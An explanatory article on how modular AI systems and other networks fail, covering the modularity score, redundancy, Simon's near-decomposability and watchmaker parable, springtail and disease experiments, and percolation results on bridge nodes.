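# Modular AI architectures, component failure and the links between modules

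## What a module, a link and a failure are

A modular AI system consists of parts that do most of their work internally and exchange relatively little with each other. The parts may be sub-networks inside a single neural network, stages of a pipeline, or separate language models that send each other messages. Developers divide systems this way because a small part costs less to run and is easier to replace, and because they hope the rest of the system will keep working when one part breaks.

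Whether the rest of a system keeps working after one module fails depends largely on the links between modules. A link can hold a damaged system together, but the same link can also carry a fault to a module that was working. Most of the theory about this comes from network science, which treats power grids, food webs, the Internet and living cells as points joined by lines. Researchers have tested only some of it on AI systems.

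### Modules and links

Network science calls the points in a network nodes and the lines between them links. In an AI system, a link is any connection through which one component affects another, such as a message, a shared file or a number passed from one layer to the next. A system's topology is the pattern of links between its components. A module is a group of components that interact much more with one another than with the rest of the system, and an inter-module link joins components in different modules.

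"Much more" needs a number, and the obvious one, a count of the links that cross between groups, doesn't work. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, gives the reason: anyone who looks for the division with the fewest crossing links can put every node into one group and reach zero. A good division is one with fewer crossing links than chance would produce. Newman and Girvan had already turned this idea into a score, the modularity Q, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. The version in *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) is the easiest to work out by hand:

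Q = sum over all modules of [ l/M − (d/2M)² ]

M is the number of links in the whole network, and l is the number inside the module. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and d is the sum of the degrees in the module. The first term is therefore the share of all links that fall inside the module. The second term is the share expected by chance. The M links have 2M ends, and d of those ends are in the module, so a random link has both ends there with probability (d/2M)². A Q of 0 means there are no more links inside modules than expected by chance, and the maximum is 1. Networks with strong modules typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

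For example, a network of six nodes could consist of two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by a link from C to D, which makes seven links in total. Each triangle has three internal links, and the degrees of its nodes add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. If each triangle is a module, it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. Worse divisions of the same network have a lower Q. It is about 0.12 if C is grouped with D, E and F instead, and exactly 0 if all six nodes are in one module.

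Extra links between the triangles also lower the score. A second link, from A to F, lowers Q to 0.25, and a third, from B to E, lowers it to about 0.17. Once every node links to every other node, the division into two triangles scores −0.1, which is worse than no division.

Q has limits that matter for questions of failure. The link from C to D counts as one link in seven whether it carries a status signal once a day or everything that D, E and F need. Analyses also often ignore the direction of links. Newman and Girvan analysed a food web without regard to which species ate which, and found that this worked well for finding groups. Ignoring direction would work badly for tracing damage, because a broken first stage in a pipeline harms the last stage, while a broken last stage usually doesn't harm the first. The algorithms also always return some division, even for a random network with no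 modules, so a division alone is weak evidence that a network has modules.

### Three kinds of modular AI system

A mixture-of-experts model is a single neural network that contains many sub-networks, called experts. A small component, the router, selects a few experts to process each piece of input, and the model combines their outputs. The experts in one layer exchange nothing directly, but they share the router and the layers before and after them.

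A pipeline passes work through trained components in a set order. *Compass* (2026) uses the example of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever fetches documents, a reranker sorts them by relevance, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from the highest-ranked ones.

In a team of agents, each agent is a language model with its own role, instructions and often tools, and the agents exchange messages. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) calls both pipelines and agent teams compound AI systems, meaning systems that use several interacting components to tackle AI tasks.

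Developers usually train the experts and router of a mixture-of-experts model together, so the parts come to fit each other. They use gradient methods, which trace an error back through the network and adjust each connection accordingly. Compound systems can't be trained this way from end to end because their components are not differentiable. As a result, according to *Optimas* (2025), components can each be well optimized and still work poorly together, since an upstream component may be tuned without regard to which inputs suit the one downstream. Testing every combination also soon takes a lot of computation. The fairly basic pipeline in *Compass* has six generators, five settings for the number of documents to retrieve, four rerankers and four reranker settings, which makes 480 configurations.

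### Failure and survival

A component fails when it stops doing its job properly. Network models usually simplify this to two states, present or gone. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers delete nodes or links by some rule and measure the connected pieces that remain. AI components can also fail by returning something wrong while they keep running. Such a failure is silent if no signal reveals the error, and work then continues on bad information.

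The effect of losing components depends on how they are selected. Random failure is the loss of components by chance, regardless of their position. Targeted removal is the loss of components chosen for their position, such as those that join modules. *Optimization of Robustness of Complex Networks* illustrates the difference with a seven-node network that breaks apart only if it loses its central node. A single random failure breaks it apart with probability 1/7, while a single targeted removal always does. A modified network withstands the loss of any one node but costs twice as much.

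A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure causes further ones. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reviews the main physics models of cascades and warns that these simplified models show how systems might behave but do not predict what a particular system will do. The warning was about real infrastructure such as power grids, but it presumably applies at least as strongly to AI systems, which the models were not built to describe.

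What it means to survive a failure is less settled than one might expect, because the word "robust" covers at least four different claims.

One is that the system stays connected. Artime and colleagues trace this to an assumption that any system, whatever its function, must at least be connected. Researchers therefore measure the giant component, the connected part that contains a sizeable share of all nodes, and look for the percolation threshold, the share of surviving nodes below which it disappears. Researchers who use this approach don't agree on when a network counts as broken. Common cut-offs for the largest remaining piece are 1%, 10%, 18% and 80% of the original size, so a network whose largest piece is half the original size has failed by the 80% cut-off but not by the other three. Artime and colleagues also concede that the size of the largest piece does not always reflect how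 well a network functions.

*Graph Vulnerability and Robustness* (2021) defines robustness as the ability to continue functioning when part of a network is damaged or attacked. *A look at the way we look at Complex Networks Robustness* (2019) instead uses "robustness" only for the capacity to resist or deter the spread of damage, which in a modular system means that the damage stays in one module. It uses "resilience" for the capacity to recover or adapt. In one model that Valdez and colleagues review, failed nodes recover after a while, but a system of finite size keeps switching between a state in which most nodes are active and one in which most are inactive.

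Even in a very small system, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the six nodes from earlier are agents. A, B and C research a question, D, E and F write a report on it, and C sends the findings to D. On Monday C misreads a source and passes on a wrong figure. Every agent is running and every link works, so the system passes the connectivity test. But the report is wrong, and a fault that began in the research module has reached the writing module. Recovery depends on whether anyone checks the figure. On Tuesday C sends complete and correct findings, and an hour later the link from C to D breaks permanently. The network is now split in half and fails the connectivity test, but the report is fine. Judged by connectivity alone, the system does better on Monday than on Tuesday, even though only Monday's report is wrong.

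### Why division is not redundancy

Redundancy means having more components than the task strictly requires, so that one can fail without stopping the work. It is easy to mistake this benefit for one of modularity, but reliability engineering has simple formulas for separating the two. In a series system, the first component failure stops everything, and the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, calculates the system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its components. A parallel system fails only when every component has failed, so its probability of failure is the product of the components' failure probabilities. Both rules assume that components fail independently.

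Here is what they give for five stages that each work 95% of the time:

| System | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Five stages in series, perfect links | 0.95⁵ | 77% |
| The same, with four links at 99% each | 0.95⁵ × 0.99⁴ | 74% |
| Every stage duplicated, perfect links | (1 − 0.05²)⁵ | 99% |
| Every stage duplicated, four links at 99% each | (1 − 0.05²)⁵ × 0.99⁴ | 95% |

Splitting a program that works 77% of the time into five stages that each work 95% of the time does not make it more reliable. The links between stages can also fail, which lowers reliability by three percentage points. All the improvement comes from duplicating the stages. Once each stage has a duplicate, the links become the main weakness. Together they fail about 4% of the time, compared with a little over 1% for the five pairs of stages.

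"Series" describes how a system responds to failure rather than how its parts are laid out. The textbook chapter *Reliability* (2002) illustrates this with a stereo that has a CD player, an amplifier and two speakers. The same stereo is 92.2% reliable if both speakers have to work and 96.0% reliable if one is enough. Likewise, a retrieval pipeline that loses its reranker may still produce an answer, though a worse one. If the user accepts that answer, the strict series figure for the pipeline's reliability is too low.

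Duplicates also help less when their failures are not independent. In the chapter's second example, a spacecraft carries three computers, each 90% reliable, and acts on any result that at least two of them agree on. If the computers fail independently, this raises reliability to 97.2%. But if all three run the same faulty program, the vote is no better than a single computer. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason.

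Spares also need a connection that brings them into use. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose single computer has a 45% chance of lasting a two-year mission. Adding a second computer that stays off until the first one fails raises the chance to 81%. This calculation leaves out the switch between them, though. If the switch works only nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 77%.

Topologically, redundancy and modularity conflict. Navlakha, He and colleagues (2014), in *Topological properties of robust biological and computational networks*, point out that the most redundant network possible links every node to every other. Such a network has alternative paths everywhere but no modules, as in the fully linked version of the six-node network, which scored −0.1. They also note that so many links couple the components, so local failures can cascade more easily.

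### What a link can do

So a link may help or harm, and it helps to be specific about how. Links do four things that bear on failure:

- A link can hold the system together. Valdez and colleagues use the name connectivity links for those that attach nodes to the main body of their own network.
- It can supply a needed input. If the component at one end fails, the component at the other end cannot work at all. This is a dependency link.
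- It can pass on load. When an electrical substation fails, in the example that *Graph Vulnerability and Robustness* uses, the load moves to other substations, and those may fail in turn. Requests that move from a dead server to the remaining ones can have the same effect.
- It can carry an error. Both components are running, the link works, and what travels along it is wrong, as with agent C on Monday.

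A link that holds a system together or supplies an input causes harm when it breaks, while one that passes on load or carries an error causes harm when it works. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Valdez and colleagues observe that if B's failure sends extra load to A and A fails as a result, then A in effect depended on B all along. They still distinguish the two cases because the outcome of an overload depends on the order in which parts fail, while that of fixed dependencies depends only on the topology.

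One link may also do several of these things at once. In a retrieval pipeline, the link from retriever to generator keeps the pipeline connected and supplies the text the generator works from. It also passes on load, since more documents mean more text to process, and it passes on an error if the retriever fetches a false document. Cutting the link would stop the error but leave the generator without its input. Adding a second retriever would make the supply more reliable, but it would also add another source of false documents.

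## Why modules are expected to contain a local failure

If links can carry faults, a system with few links between its parts should lose less when one part fails. This argument is much older than today's AI systems. It assumes that failures start locally, that modules influence each other only weakly or slowly, and that a module can do something useful without the others. Any of these assumptions can be false, but when all three hold, a failure disables roughly one module.

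Failures may start in several modules at once, and a module's boundary can't keep out a fault that starts inside it. Suppose a system has 100 components divided equally among ten modules. If all ten components in one module fail, the other nine modules have no fault inside them. If ten components fail at random, they affect between six and seven modules on average. A common-cause failure, like that of the three spacecraft computers, is worse still because it can affect every module.

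A small number of links also doesn't guarantee a weak influence, as the single link from C to D in the six-node network showed. *Modularity and the Spread of Perturbations in Complex Dynamical Systems* (Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha, 2015) looks for the division of a system that best confines disturbances and calls the resulting parts modules. These modules contain disturbances more or less by definition, but the boxes on a developer's diagram may not be modules in this sense.

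The premise that the remaining modules stay useful after one fails does not hold when a dependency link joins two modules. If a research module fails, the writing module that depends on it may still work but have no material to write from.

### Near-decomposability

Simon (1962) gave the idea of weak influence its standard form in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends only on the others' aggregate behavior, not on their internal details.

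His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For each pair of cubicles i and j, r_ij is the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no wall in common. If the cubicles are grouped by room in a table of these rates, all the large entries sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε.

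Suppose the building has three equal rooms and one starts out 9 degrees warmer than the others. After several hours, the cubicles in the warm room have reached the same temperature, while the other two rooms have barely changed. After several days, all three rooms are at nearly the same temperature, and the two cooler ones have each gained 3 degrees. The walls only delayed the spread of heat. Near-decomposability likewise delays the spread of a fault, which helps only if someone repairs the fault in the meantime.

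Heat is also a fairly favorable example of containment, because there is a fixed amount of it and it thins out as it spreads. An error doesn't shrink in this way when one agent copies a wrong figure from another.

Simon considered an economy nearly decomposable because the price of a commodity depends mostly on a few other prices, but he acknowledged that consumption is an exception, with strong ties to most of the rest of the economy. A router in a mixture-of-experts model is similar because all the experts in its layer depend on it.

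He also illustrated how modules can stand alone with the empire of Alexander the Great. When Alexander died, it broke up into some of the large political units from which it had been assembled, but did not disintegrate further. He left it to historians to decide whether they could learn anything from the example.

### The two watchmakers

Simon's better-known argument is about how complex things get built. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers phoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

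Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. The probability that Tempus completes a watch he has started is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. The probability that Hora completes a subassembly is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is about double the correct figure, because he assumed that Hora adds an average of five parts per attempt. That is true only of interrupted attempts, and nine in ten attempts reach the full ten parts.

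If each step is interrupted with probability p, the expected number of steps needed to get n uninterrupted ones in a row is exactly ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p, a standard result. The table uses this formula for both men, counting the time to add one part as one step. The last column assumes that Hora takes ten steps instead of one to join a finished subassembly, so there is also ten times as long for the phone to ring while he does it.

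| Chance of interruption per step | Tempus | Hora | Hora, with slow joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 2,962 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 2,163 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 2,106 |

At a 1% interruption rate, Hora is about 2,000 times as fast, and slow joins barely reduce his lead. At 0.1%, he is ahead only if joins are quick. At 0.01%, Tempus is slightly faster even with quick joins, because Hora has 110 extra joins to make and there are almost no interruptions to guard against. The huge advantage in the parable therefore depends on frequent interruptions. Simon said that his assumptions were not very realistic and that nobody should take the number seriously, although he thought it understated the advantage.

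The parable also assumes that the joints in a finished subassembly never fail. Suppose instead that each of the 111 assemblies in a finished watch has a 1% chance of coming apart in use, and that the watch stops if any of them does. Then only 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%, of Hora's watches keep running. The rule for series systems applies here too, with joints in place of stages.

In the watchmaker parable, Hora's method protects finished work while a watch is being built. It doesn't help a watch that is already running, which presumably stops if one of its ten main subassemblies stops. A team of agents that saves the result of each stage protects its finished work in the same way, because a crash loses only the work of the current stage. But saving results does not stop a bad result from reaching the next stage.

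### An experiment with springtails

Ecologists began to speculate in the 1970s that systems divided into modules would contain damage better. According to a commentary in *Science* by Sales-Pardo (2017), experimental evidence was lacking until a study in the same issue tested the idea. In that study, *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact*, Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) kept populations of *Folsomia candida*, a soil-dwelling springtail, in a network of connected patches. They disturbed one local population and measured how far the impact spread within its module and beyond. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within that module.

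*Networks on the workbench*, an earlier conference abstract by the same team (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), describes more of the design. Hundreds of springtails moved freely between the patches. The team severely reduced the population of one patch and used image recognition to track the numbers before and after. Among patches at the same network distance from the damage, they found fewer springtails in those inside the damaged module than in those outside it.

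That comparison matters because patches in the same module also tend to be closer together, so the result might otherwise have shown only that damage fades with distance. If two patches are both two steps from the damage and the one in the same module as the damage loses more animals, distance can't be the reason.

It is less clear whether modularity had any disadvantage for the springtails. The 2014 abstract reported no relation between modularity and the total number of animals in networks of equal size. In 2017 the team also analysed a mathematical model of the system, in which more modular networks held fewer animals as long as nothing disturbed them. With even a small local disturbance, the protection of the other patches offset this loss. As with the watchmakers, modularity may therefore be a disadvantage when there are no disturbances.

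The experiment is good evidence that weak links can confine damage, but its design ensured that the other two premises held. The team damaged only one patch, so the failure was local. Each patch also had its own breeding population, so it could presumably survive for some time without migrants. A pipeline stage can't keep working without its input. *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks* later examined the same question in a field experiment with seaweed.

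### Where modularity helps little or does harm

The idea ecologists discussed in the 1970s came from Robert May, who suggested in 1972 that model communities of species would be more stable if their interactions were arranged in blocks. A stable community is one that can recover from small disturbances. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) tested this in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, using simulated communities of 1,000 species in two modules, in which 20% of all possible pairs interacted.

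They recorded the effect of each species on every other in a matrix and calculated its rightmost eigenvalue, which shows how strongly the species must limit their own growth for a small disturbance to die out. They then compared each modular community with one that had the same kinds of interactions arranged at random.

Modularity helped moderately when the two modules were about the same size and the average effect of one species on another was negative. If the average effect was zero or positive, modularity made no difference to modules of similar size. It was mostly harmful when the modules differed in size. The benefit also became negligible once the simulations included the structure of a food web, in which larger species eat smaller ones. Placing most interactions between modules was often far worse than placing them at random, so these results don't support linking modules heavily.

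Part of the explanation is that Grilli and colleagues kept the total number of interactions fixed, so every link they removed between modules was replaced by one inside a module. In the undivided community, each species has about 200 partners. If the community splits into two separate halves, each species still has about 200 partners, all in its own half. If it splits into modules of 250 and 750 species with the same density of links, each species has about 80 partners in the smaller module and about 240 in the larger one. When positive and negative effects balance out, more partners make a module less stable, and the community is only as stable as its least stable module. A developer who replaces messages between groups of agents with more messages inside each group makes a similar exchange.

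None of this contradicts the springtail experiment. If two modules have no links between them and one is unstable, the whole community is unstable by May's measure. Containment is still perfect, because nothing that happens in one module can reach the other.

Links between modules can even stabilize a system. *Food-web complexity, meta-community complexity and community stability* (Mougi and Kondoh, 2016) modelled several local food webs joined together and found that adding more webs and more connections among them stabilized the whole system. The best number of connections may therefore be well above zero, and a similar trade-off arises for links that pass on load.

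Disease is a closer parallel to a spreading fault. In *Unraveling the disease consequences and mechanisms of modular structure*, Sah, Leu and colleagues (2017) analysed the social networks of 43 animal species and used the results to model outbreaks. Modularity had little effect on disease risk except in extreme cases, above a threshold. Outbreaks in those cases were smaller but lasted longer, because networks with many close-knit subgroups trapped infections in a few of them and delayed their spread to the rest. The usual view, described in *Social structure contains epidemics and regulates individual roles in disease transmission*, is that epidemics are smaller and slower in more modular populations generally.

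One likely reason for such a threshold is that a pathogen needs to cross a boundary only once. Suppose 20 contacts join an infected group to its neighbours, and each passes on the infection with probability 10%. The chance that at least one does is 88%. Halving the contacts to 10 lowers the chance only to 65%, while cutting them to two lowers it to 19%.

Later work on a larger set of animals also found a limited effect. *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* (Wijayatilake, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) simulated infections on 580 real networks from 65 species and timed how long each took to reach 75% of the animals. Modularity slowed infection only in networks with many communities, and more so when these were similar in size. In one estimate, at an average number of communities, infection spread faster in more modular networks. All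 the measured predictors together, including network size, density and the type of contagion, explained only about 14% of the variation in spread times.

Recovery also matters when comparing these results. Animals in the 2026 simulations never recovered, so modules could delay an infection but could not end it. In a model with recovery, like the one Sah and colleagues used, a delay can contain the infection if the infected animals recover before they pass it on. Recovery has the same role here as repair in the case of the overheated room.

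The studies also differ in what spreads. A depleted springtail patch presumably harms its neighbours by sending them fewer migrants, and the shortage in each patch shrinks as more patches share it. A pathogen, by contrast, multiplies in each animal it reaches. None of these experiments or simulations tested AI systems, whose faults could follow either pattern.

Modules can also speed up one kind of spread. Wijayatilake and colleagues simulated a behaviour that animals were likely to adopt only once about half of their contacts had. It spread faster in networks with high modularity and many communities, probably because members of a close-knit group reinforce each other. If agents accept a wrong answer only after several others have repeated it, dividing them into small groups might help the error spread.

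## Bridge nodes and the splitting of a modular network

Sparse links between modules can slow the spread of damage, but they are also the only connections between them. If the few components that hold those links fail, the system can split into disconnected pieces. How easily it splits depends on which components fail. The standard tool for studying this is percolation theory, the mathematics of how connected groups of nodes form and break up as nodes are added or removed.

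### How percolation works

Consider a very large network in which links join nodes at random and each node has four links on average. As nodes are deleted at random, the giant component shrinks. It holds about 40% of the original nodes when half have been deleted, and 9% when 70% have been deleted. At 75% it disappears and only small fragments remain, so the percolation threshold is a surviving share of 25%.

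A counting argument explains the threshold. In this kind of network, a surviving node reached along one link has four further links on average, because well-linked nodes are easier to reach, and this exactly makes up for the link already used. If a share p of all nodes survives, those four links lead to an average of 4p surviving nodes. The connected piece keeps growing if 4p is above 1, because each step then reaches more nodes than the last, and stops growing if 4p is below 1. The threshold is therefore p = 1/4, or 1/k for a mean degree of k.

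The size of the giant component follows from similar reasoning. Let S be the share of the original nodes that belong to it. A node belongs if it has survived and at least one of its links leads into the giant component. The chance that none of them does is e^(−kS), which gives

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

For k = 4, this equation produces the 40% and the 9% above.

### Removing the bridge nodes

*Resilience of modular complex networks* (Shai, Kenett and colleagues, 2014) extended this reasoning to a network of m equal modules. Each node has on average k_intra links inside its own module and k_inter links to other modules, all placed at random.

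In this model, modularity neither helps nor harms a network under random failure. A node reached along a link leads on to p × (k_intra + k_inter) surviving nodes, whichever modules they are in, so the threshold depends only on the total mean degree. If that is 4, random failure has to remove 75% of the nodes to break up the network, whether one link in forty crosses between modules or one in two.

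The result changes when only bridge nodes fail. Because the links are random, the chance that a node has no inter-module link is e^(−k_inter). These ordinary nodes all survive. If inter-module links are scarce, the ordinary nodes in each module hold together without help, and the remaining bridge nodes are enough to join the modules. The network splits only when every bridge node is gone, which happens at a surviving share of

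p_c = e^(−k_inter)

At k_inter = 0.5 this is 0.607, so removing 39% of the nodes splits the network. At k_inter = 0.1, removing 9.5% is enough, about an eighth of what random failure requires.

The formula stops working once bridge nodes are so common that the modules depend on them to stay connected internally. An ordinary node has k_intra links, and a share e^(−k_inter) of them lead to other ordinary nodes. The ordinary nodes therefore hold together only if k_intra × e^(−k_inter) is above 1, by the same counting argument as before. With a total mean degree of 4, the product falls to 1 at k_inter ≈ 1.07. At higher values of k_inter, losing only some of the bridge nodes breaks up the modules and the network together.

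The table applies the model to a total mean degree of 4. Random failure has to remove 75% of the nodes in every row.

| Inter-module links per node (k_inter) | Share of nodes that are bridge nodes | Removal of bridge nodes that splits the network, as a share of all nodes | Share of each module still connected after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 39% | 50% |
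| 1.0 | 63% | 63% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 86% | about two-thirds | only fragments |

A system can also move from one regime to the other as it gains modules. Shai and colleagues hold constant how much more probable a link is inside a module than between modules. Each extra module gives every node more potential partners outside its own module. If a link is 100 times as probable inside a module as between modules and the mean degree stays at 4, the change comes at about 38 modules.

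### What remains after a split

When there are few links between modules, the giant component stays large until the last bridge nodes are removed, then shrinks suddenly. For example, with four modules and a k_inter of 0.1, it holds nearly 87.5% of the original nodes just before the network splits. Just after the split, the largest piece is a single module with about 22% of the original nodes, which counts as a failure under the 80% cut-off but not under the 18% one.

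Shai and colleagues describe the modules in this regime as almost unaffected internally. This fits the first row of the table but not the second, where each module has lost half its nodes from its connected core. In one of the team's own simulations, close to total collapse, the modules still in the giant component held only 14.6% of their original nodes, though they kept more of their structure than they would have under random failure.

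Whether the split matters depends on whether the modules can work alone, as the springtail patches could for a while. A pipeline stage can't work alone, but percolation theory gives the same result for both cases.

Splitting the network can also be the goal when its links carry something harmful, such as a disease. Shai and colleagues point out that vaccinating people who link different communities, such as business travellers, would stop an epidemic with fewer vaccinations than choosing people at random. By the same calculation as before, vaccinating 9.5% of the population in this way would protect a population that otherwise needs 75% coverage.

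### Targeted removal in real networks

The modules in real networks aren't labelled, so anyone who wants to remove the bridge nodes must find the modules first. In *Fast Fragmentation of Networks Using Module-Based Attacks*, Requião da Cunha, González-Avella and Gonçalves (2015) used an algorithm to divide each network into modules, then listed the nodes that link different modules. They ranked these nodes by betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node, and deleted them in that order.

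The most striking case is the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes. Removing 142 of them, less than 3%, by the module-based method broke the grid into pieces of fewer than 210 nodes each. Removing the same number by degree or betweenness alone left more than 4,000 nodes connected. Across ten real networks, the module-based method always did more damage than betweenness alone, and its advantage generally grew with the modularity Q.

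Requião da Cunha and colleagues attribute a good part of this advantage to the nodes their method skips. It skips a node if the node's inter-module links have already lost their other end, or if the node lies outside the largest remaining piece. The betweenness ranking has no such rule and can waste removals on nodes that no longer matter. They also fixed both lists in advance, and expect a smaller gap if the rankings are recalculated after each removal. For each network, they reported the best result from twenty runs of the module-finding algorithms. The power-grid result is therefore good evidence that a few bridge nodes can hold a large network together, but weaker evidence of how much better this method is than a well-run alternative.

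In a Facebook network from the same study, finding the modules added little because the bridge nodes were also the hubs, the nodes with the most links. Removing five of them reduced the largest piece to about 6% of the network. Choosing nodes by betweenness alone required only three more removals to achieve the same result.

How abruptly the network splits also depends on how modular it is. In *Modularity affects the robustness of scale-free model and real-world social networks*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020) simulated networks with a few heavily linked hubs and divided them into five modules. When they removed nodes by degree or betweenness, the networks broke up abruptly only if they had more than about 24 links within modules for every link between modules. In Shai's model at mean degree 4, the split is already abrupt at a ratio of about three to one. The two studies use different networks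 and different methods of removal. Shai and colleagues delete only bridge nodes, whereas removing nodes by degree also deletes some from the interior of modules.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 12 real social networks. Networks with higher modularity were less robust to the removal of nodes in order of betweenness, but robustness did not drop suddenly at any particular value of Q. The team suggests that differences in the networks' other properties may hide such a drop.

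### Very strong modules

Hayashi and Ogawa (2025) asked in *Universal vulnerability in strong modular networks with various degree distributions* whether a better distribution of links could protect a strongly modular network. They generated networks of 10,000 nodes and about 20,000 links, ranging from networks dominated by hubs to those where every node had nearly the same number of links. A more equal distribution makes networks without strong modules harder to break up.

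They then divided the nodes into between 5 and 200 equal modules and rewired links from between modules to within them. Each node kept its number of links, so only the modularity (Q) changed. To score robustness, they removed nodes one by one and averaged the size of the largest connected piece over the whole process. When they removed bridge nodes first, the score fell sharply once Q exceeded about 0.8, whatever the distribution of links. Networks in which every node had the same number of links lost most of their advantage. Strong modularity made much less difference when they removed the nodes with the most links first.

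A Q of 0.8 is a poor guide to a safe limit. For equal modules with equal numbers of links, Q is the share of links inside modules minus 1/m, where m is the number of modules. With five modules, Q cannot exceed 0.8 and approaches it only when almost no links run between modules. With 200 modules, a Q of 0.8 still leaves about one link in five between modules. The same Q can therefore describe a network with a handful of links between modules or one with thousands.

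Hayashi and Ogawa also calculated each network's algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from its links. It is the rate at which the last differences fade when something like heat diffuses through the network, as when the rooms in Simon's building reach the same temperature. Among networks with Q above 0.8, those with low algebraic connectivity were the easiest to break up by removing bridge nodes, with a correlation of 0.95.

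Algebraic connectivity shows the trade-off between keeping a network connected and containing what spreads through it. In the six-node network of two triangles, it rises from about 0.44 with one link between the triangles to 2 with three. The extra links make the network harder to split, but anything diffusing through it also evens out more than four times as fast. Hayashi and Ogawa recommend balancing links within and between modules rather than making the modules as dense as possible. The right balance depends on whether separation or spread would do more harm, which their calculations don't address.

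### Why concentrating the links can help

In Shai's model, bridge nodes are ordinary nodes that happen to have an inter-module link, but in many real systems only a few nodes can have one. An airport, for example, needs long runways and passport control before it can take international flights, but adding more routes is then fairly cheap. Dong, Fan and colleagues modeled this in *Resilience of networks with community structure behaves as if under an external field* (2018). They joined two modules through a share r of their nodes and removed nodes from the whole network at random.

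They compare the bridge nodes to a magnetic field. A heated magnet loses its magnetization at a critical temperature, but an outside field preserves some of it. In the network, removing nodes corresponds to heating, and the giant component to the magnetization. A single module with mean degree 4 loses its giant component when only 25% of its nodes survive. If the two modules share any bridge nodes, some of the giant component remains at that point. Its size is proportional to the square root of r, so four times as many bridge nodes preserve twice as much of it.

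This doesn't necessarily contradict the result that modularity makes no difference under random failure, because the two studies built their networks differently. Shai and colleagues compared networks with the same total number of links, while Dong and colleagues added links between modules to the existing ones. The bridge nodes in Dong and colleagues' model are also extreme hubs. In one simulation, each module had 100 million nodes, only 0.01% of them bridge nodes, and there were 100 million links between the modules. Each bridge node therefore had about 10,000 links to the other module.

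Concentrating the links between modules in such hubs protects the system against random failure but exposes it to targeted removal. If three-quarters of all nodes fail at random, about a quarter of the bridge nodes survive, and each still has thousands of working links. However, anyone who knows which nodes are the bridges can separate the modules by removing 0.01% of the network.

If the number of links is fixed, adding bridge nodes also helps only up to a point. In *Resilience of spatial networks with inter-links behaving as an external field*, Fan, Dong and colleagues (2018) joined two square grids whose nodes otherwise link only to their immediate neighbours. The combined network withstood the most random failure when about 5% of the nodes were bridge nodes. When they joined the European and North American railway networks with 1,864 links, the number of direct flights between the continents,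 the best share was about 1%.

If there are more bridge nodes than this, each has fewer inter-module links, and the connections between them fail sooner. If there are fewer, the well-linked core is probably too small to count, because the grid result required a giant component of at least 1% of the nodes. The 5% and 1% figures are specific to these networks and this cut-off.

### Modules that overlap

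Modules can also be joined by shared members. In a company, a manager who oversees several teams belongs to all of them. In *Robustness and modular structure in networks*, Bagrow, Lehmann and Ahn (2015) studied what happens to such systems when members fail at random and each module needs a minimum share of its members to work.

The analysis tracks two networks. In the first, the nodes are members, and two members are linked if they belong to the same module. In the second, the nodes are modules, and two modules are linked if they share a surviving member. A module that has lost too many members to work drops out of the second network, but its surviving members stay in the first.

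Suppose each member belongs to three modules, each module has three members, and a module fails if it loses even one. The counting argument gives both thresholds:

- A member belongs to two modules besides the one through which the search arrived. Each has two other members, and each of those survives with probability p. The search reaches 4p new members, so the members stay connected as long as p is above 1/4.
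- A working module has two members besides the one through which the search arrived, and each belongs to two other modules. Those modules work only if both of their remaining members survive, which has probability p². The search reaches 4p² new modules, so the modules stay connected only if p is above 1/2.

When between a quarter and a half of the members survive, the network of members still has a giant component but the network of modules does not. Even when half survive, only one module in eight still has all three of its members. An observer who checked only whether the members were connected would conclude that the network could lose more of them and stay connected.

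The gap remained when Bagrow and colleagues let modules survive with fewer members, reduced the number of links inside them, or made well-linked members more likely to fail, although the last change narrowed it. They found the same pattern in a metabolic network, a protein network, a set of web pages and a network of brain activity. They had to infer these networks' modules with an algorithm and assume how many members each module needed to survive, so the data support the difference in connectivity but don't show that any biological function stopped.

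Extra links between members of different modules would help to keep the members connected, but they would not replace the missing members of a failed module. Modularity makes no difference to when random failure breaks Shai's network apart, but the modules can stop working much earlier if each needs most of its members.

### Bridge nodes in AI systems

None of these studies tested an AI system, so applying their findings to one is an analogy. Several common components of AI systems fit the definition of a bridge node, because each may join modules that have no other connection. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. A shared memory is a store that several agents read from and write to. A gateway is a service through which agents reach models or outside tools.

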